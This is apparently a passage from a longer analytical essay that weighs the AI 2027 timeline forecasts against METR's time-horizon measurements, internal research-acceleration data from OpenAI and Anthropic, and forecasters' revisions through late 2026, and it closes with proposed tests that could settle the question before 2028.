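- The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters decided that they had overestimated it at the start.

Averaging the 15 individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, gave 75% even in the first grading. AI Futures Project rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Its reasoning is sound, since growth in computing power was easier to predict than what AI could do with it.

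At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. But a single percentage is a poor guide to a scenario in which most of the change comes at the end. The forecasters did not expect to be confident by the end of 2026 about whether that change would begin in 2027.

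### Why the forecasters moved later, then earlier

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had been 2028, but by the end of the year he did not expect even the automated coder, an earlier milestone, until late 2029. Lifland's median moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder, when AI 2027 came out, to early 2032 for the similar automated coder.

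The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in mid-2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030. METR's data was a major reason for the change. The forecasters switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

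Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. It reflects his judgment of how useful the model was, and no measurement of time horizons could have supplied it. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to evidence from outside METR too, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The revision is therefore only partly independent confirmation of a faster trend. (Their still earlier dates of November 2026, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rest mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.)

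### One speed-up or continuing acceleration?

All these results show faster growth since 2024 than before, but AI 2027's superexponential curve requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR's doubling times get shorter when the calculation leaves out older models, but a single speedup around 2024 would produce the same pattern.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. That looks like gradual acceleration, but the 2025 figure covers only part of the year and a handful of models. Greenblatt saw progress as somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by that summer, and Opus 4.6 passed it about six months later.

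Later estimates fit a constant, faster rate better than a steadily falling doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. TH2 gave the same figure in November, when a steadily falling doubling time might have produced a shorter one. However, the switch from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 had already shown that new tasks can shift the result by a fifth.

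Even an exact average doubling time of 3.6 months would not rule out AI 2027's curve. Suppose the doubling time was 4.5 months in March 2025 and each doubling has taken 10% less time than the one before, as in the forecast's superexponential case. By November 2026, 20 months later, the horizon would have doubled 5.6 times, an average of 3.6 months per doubling, and the doubling time would have fallen to 2.5 months. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would give the same total growth, nearly 50-fold. To tell the two apart, METR would need to show that horizons grew faster in the second half of the period than in the first, using the same tasks throughout. The broken series and the wide intervals for models since Opus 4.6 make this very hard.

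In March 2025, METR suggested that the cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. That could explain a one-time change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Companies can multiply spending on it many times over only while that share is small. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support. It found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, but none on a machine-learning test in a format that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. That test had only about a year of earlier data, so a change could have gone unnoticed. TH2's figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of the predicted slowdown so far.

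Nguyen and Fithian's analysis bears on the other argument for acceleration, that longer tasks become relatively easier. If they do, the curve that converts human time into difficulty should flatten at long tasks, and steady progress in ability would then produce ever larger increases in the length of tasks AI can complete. But beyond the flat stretch that ends at 30 minutes, the curve is close to a straight line up to the longest tasks, at about 30 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result also matched METR's plot almost exactly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's data therefore give no sign that tasks become relatively easier once they take several hours. The data can't show whether the curve becomes flatter or steeper beyond 30 hours, and Lifland expected substantial acceleration only beyond that point.

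## Is the time horizon a fair leading indicator, and could it settle the question before 2028?

The time horizon fairly indicates how fast AI is improving at work that a computer can check. It is a much weaker guide to when AI will take over AI research, which also involves messy work inside companies and judgment about what to try next. Measurements before 2028 could show that AI 2027's timeline was too fast, but they are unlikely to settle whether growth is superexponential, because the rival curves stay close together until well into 2027.

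### Do METR's tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that can be scored automatically, and METR compares AIs with skilled people who are new to the task. Most jobs involve other people and work that is harder to score this way. METR therefore warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR later found that AI did substantially worse when researchers judged the whole result instead of only running automatic tests. In March 2026, it reported that projects would not accept many of the AI code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

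Witkin concludes from such problems in *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved." The original tasks involved no other agents, and few penalized a single mistake. When METR scored its tasks for messiness, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But that figure is for models from early 2025, and the best measured horizon grew about twelvefold in the following year. The messier tasks may also have been longer, which would explain part of the low score.

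Witkin mainly criticizes the human baselines. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original study had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, mostly by people from METR employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task won the bonus for speed, so most had a reason to work slowly. About a third of all HCAST tasks also have public solutions, which models may have memorized.

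METR replies that errors in the level of the horizons leave the trend intact. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. Specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, yet save little time on short ones. Suppose they still took one minute on a one-minute task but finished an eight-hour task in 48 minutes. The two tasks would then be 5.6 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and a 3.6-month doubling time would become 5.7 months.

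METR's recordings suggest an error in the opposite direction as well. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would shorten the short tasks most, and so reduce the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, although Witkin had expected enormous intervals. That analysis used the same testers, so it can't show what specialists would have done. Memorized solutions explain the trend less convincingly, because METR's newer suites include many new tasks and show growth at least about as fast. Witkin is right that a horizon shouldn't be read as the length of real work an AI can do, but hasn't shown that the growth isn't real.

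METR's method may also understate progress. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so an AI could match them without ever reaching a 50% success rate on very long ones. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AIs with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed success rate. It dated human-level performance to early 2026, or late 2026 with a stronger human baseline. Matching outside testers on these tasks is still far from replacing a company's researchers, as data from inside the companies now show.

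### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared such data with the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. He measures the gap as a ratio, dividing a projected 80% horizon by one estimated from a company's internal results. Most of the projections convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, into the horizon METR would be expected to measure.

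Naam's largest ratios compare a projected 26.7 hours with internal horizons that work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal estimates throughout, the hours in the table follow from the ratios.

| Projected 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI score of the company's own model | 33 times (6.6 hours) | 41 times (6.2 hours) |
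| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times (22 hours) | 114 times (17 hours) |
| Converted from the leading ECI score on September 1, 2026 | 133 times (26.7 hours) | 177 times (26.7 hours) |

OpenAI's published results can be used to check Naam's 12-minute figure. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate can be converted into time horizons with METR's logistic formula, treating those tasks as 2.8 hours long. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for the leading models METR measured in early 2026 (β = 0.6), the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 10 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, close to Naam's figure. With a steeper curve (β = 1), the 80% horizon is 36 minutes, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold.

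Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But the results for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. On the same two curves, that implies a doubling time of 2.8 or 4.6 months, and METR's 3.6 months lies in between. Researchers also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. At this task length, the internal data show a much lower level of AI ability than METR's data, but a similar rate of growth.

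A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

### How much of the gap is real?

Naam discusses three objections, and the most important is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers gave to agents were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With β = 1, the 94% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon is a quarter of it, so the internal 80% horizon would be four times too short. Correcting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to about eightfold. The 50% horizon would change much less, so it is the better basis for comparison.

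Another objection is that nobody can directly check the index's conversion to 26.7 hours, because METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Extending METR's trend from 15 minutes in March 2025, at 3.6 months per doubling, gives only seven to eight hours on September 1. Using that figure would cut the 133-fold gap to under 40-fold.

Finally, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. But an Anthropic lead can't explain the 33-fold gap, which is between OpenAI's results and a projection for OpenAI's own model.

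A substantial gap therefore remains, but AI 2027's forecast partly allowed for one. Lifland's ten-year threshold included a factor of 20 for it. If the true gap is 33-fold, his threshold is too low by less than one doubling, or about three months at METR's current rate. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half included no such factor, so applying the whole gap would add five doublings and delay his date by about 18 months.

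### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

AI research also requires choosing which questions to pursue. Companies can easily use reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that call for judgment in their November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

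This matters less for AI 2027's superhuman coder, which could get by with limited judgment if people told it what to build, than for its superhuman AI researcher, which could not. The story has AI almost matching top experts at designing experiments by January 2027. A score of zero is evidence that progress in coding has not yet brought equal progress in research judgment. It doesn't show how far away useful evaluations are, since a model could improve a lot before producing one that METR's staff would use.

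### Why AI 2027's authors put less weight on time horizons

By August 2026, the AI 2027 team saw two problems with its own use of METR's data. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that nobody knows which time horizon would indicate an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They also wrote that people disagree strongly about whether horizons grow superexponentially as companies add computing power and improve their algorithms, and that the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer.

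The group's preferred alternative was coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version of this forecast assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

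Coding uplift has a clearer target level, but its current level is uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the forecast for the automated coder to May 2029, while a starting uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

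There are good reasons to distrust the higher figure. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accepted that employees probably overestimate uplift, but argued that the growth rate would still be usable if the bias were constant. METR makes a similar argument about its human baselines.

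Another method was to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that combined revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Their overall medians still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

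### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, the forecasts moved sharply earlier because of a different kind of METR study. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data on its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

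Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027's scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

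| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (judgment about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

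These dates are less independent than they seem, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The February date also comes from model runs in which AI's research taste typically matched a median researcher's by September 2026. METR failed to get a single useful evaluation from public models, which counts against that assumption.

The range of METR's estimate matters as much as its central value. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, the central estimate of a doubling in pace puts AI's contribution at 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The low end of the range puts it at 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low end fits that expectation, while the central estimate implies much faster change.

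Outsiders can't choose between these readings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast. Mowshowitz accepts that results from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Including internal models makes that explanation harder to defend.

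"Twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. METR's estimate deserves considerable weight because its researchers saw far more than they could publish, but others would find it hard to check a forecast for 2027 that rests mainly on that estimate.

### What could settle the question before 2028?

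If the pace of progress at Anthropic has really doubled, and time horizons keep the same relation to progress, the doubling time for horizons should fall by about half. Horizons would then grow a hundredfold in a year instead of tenfold. METR's published rate shows no such change so far, but it covers only public models and may include months from before the acceleration.

A gradual acceleration would be harder to see. The table compares 80% horizons at METR's constant 3.6-month doubling time with those on the forecast's basic superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Neither column includes extra acceleration from AI doing research.

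| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| Mid-2027 | 50 hours | 125 hours |
| End of 2027 | 160 hours | 2,000 hours |

No realistic measurement could tell 16 hours from 18. Even the twelvefold difference at the end of 2027 is only about as wide as METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. METR would also need tasks that take people up to a work year, and timing a person on the longest of these would take a year, so it will have to rely on estimates of task length where the curves diverge. If acceleration starts only at horizons of weeks to months, as Lifland expected, the test will come even later, because at the constant rate 80% horizons reach a work week around May 2027 and a work month around the start of 2028.

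The scenario's dates are easier to refute. If companies still depend on human coders after spring 2027, the scenario's superhuman coder is late, regardless of the time-horizon trend. The forecasters' November prediction is also much riskier than the original scenario. If they give a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a skeptic gives it 5%, a year without one would favor the skeptic by about 2.4 to 1. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would invalidate the test.

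Several readings together would be more informative than the horizon alone:

| Measure in late 2027 | Favors AI 2027's authors | Favors the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon | more than 1,000 hours, with doubling times falling on one unchanged suite | 160 hours or less |
| OpenAI's unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks | above 90%, with growing success on week-long tasks | below 75% |
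| AI-designed evaluations | METR's staff regularly use them | METR's staff still find almost none useful |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | at least three times the old rate, with public evidence | back to around 1.3 times |

The dividing lines are matters of judgment, but the one for OpenAI is based on extending a recent trend. If the odds of success keep rising as they did from March to October 2026, agents will complete about 84% of those tasks in October 2027. A much higher figure would suggest acceleration, although some tasks may be impossible, which would keep the maximum below 100%.

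OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, just outside this window and six months after the more capable system appears in AI 2027's story. In September 2026, in a post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.
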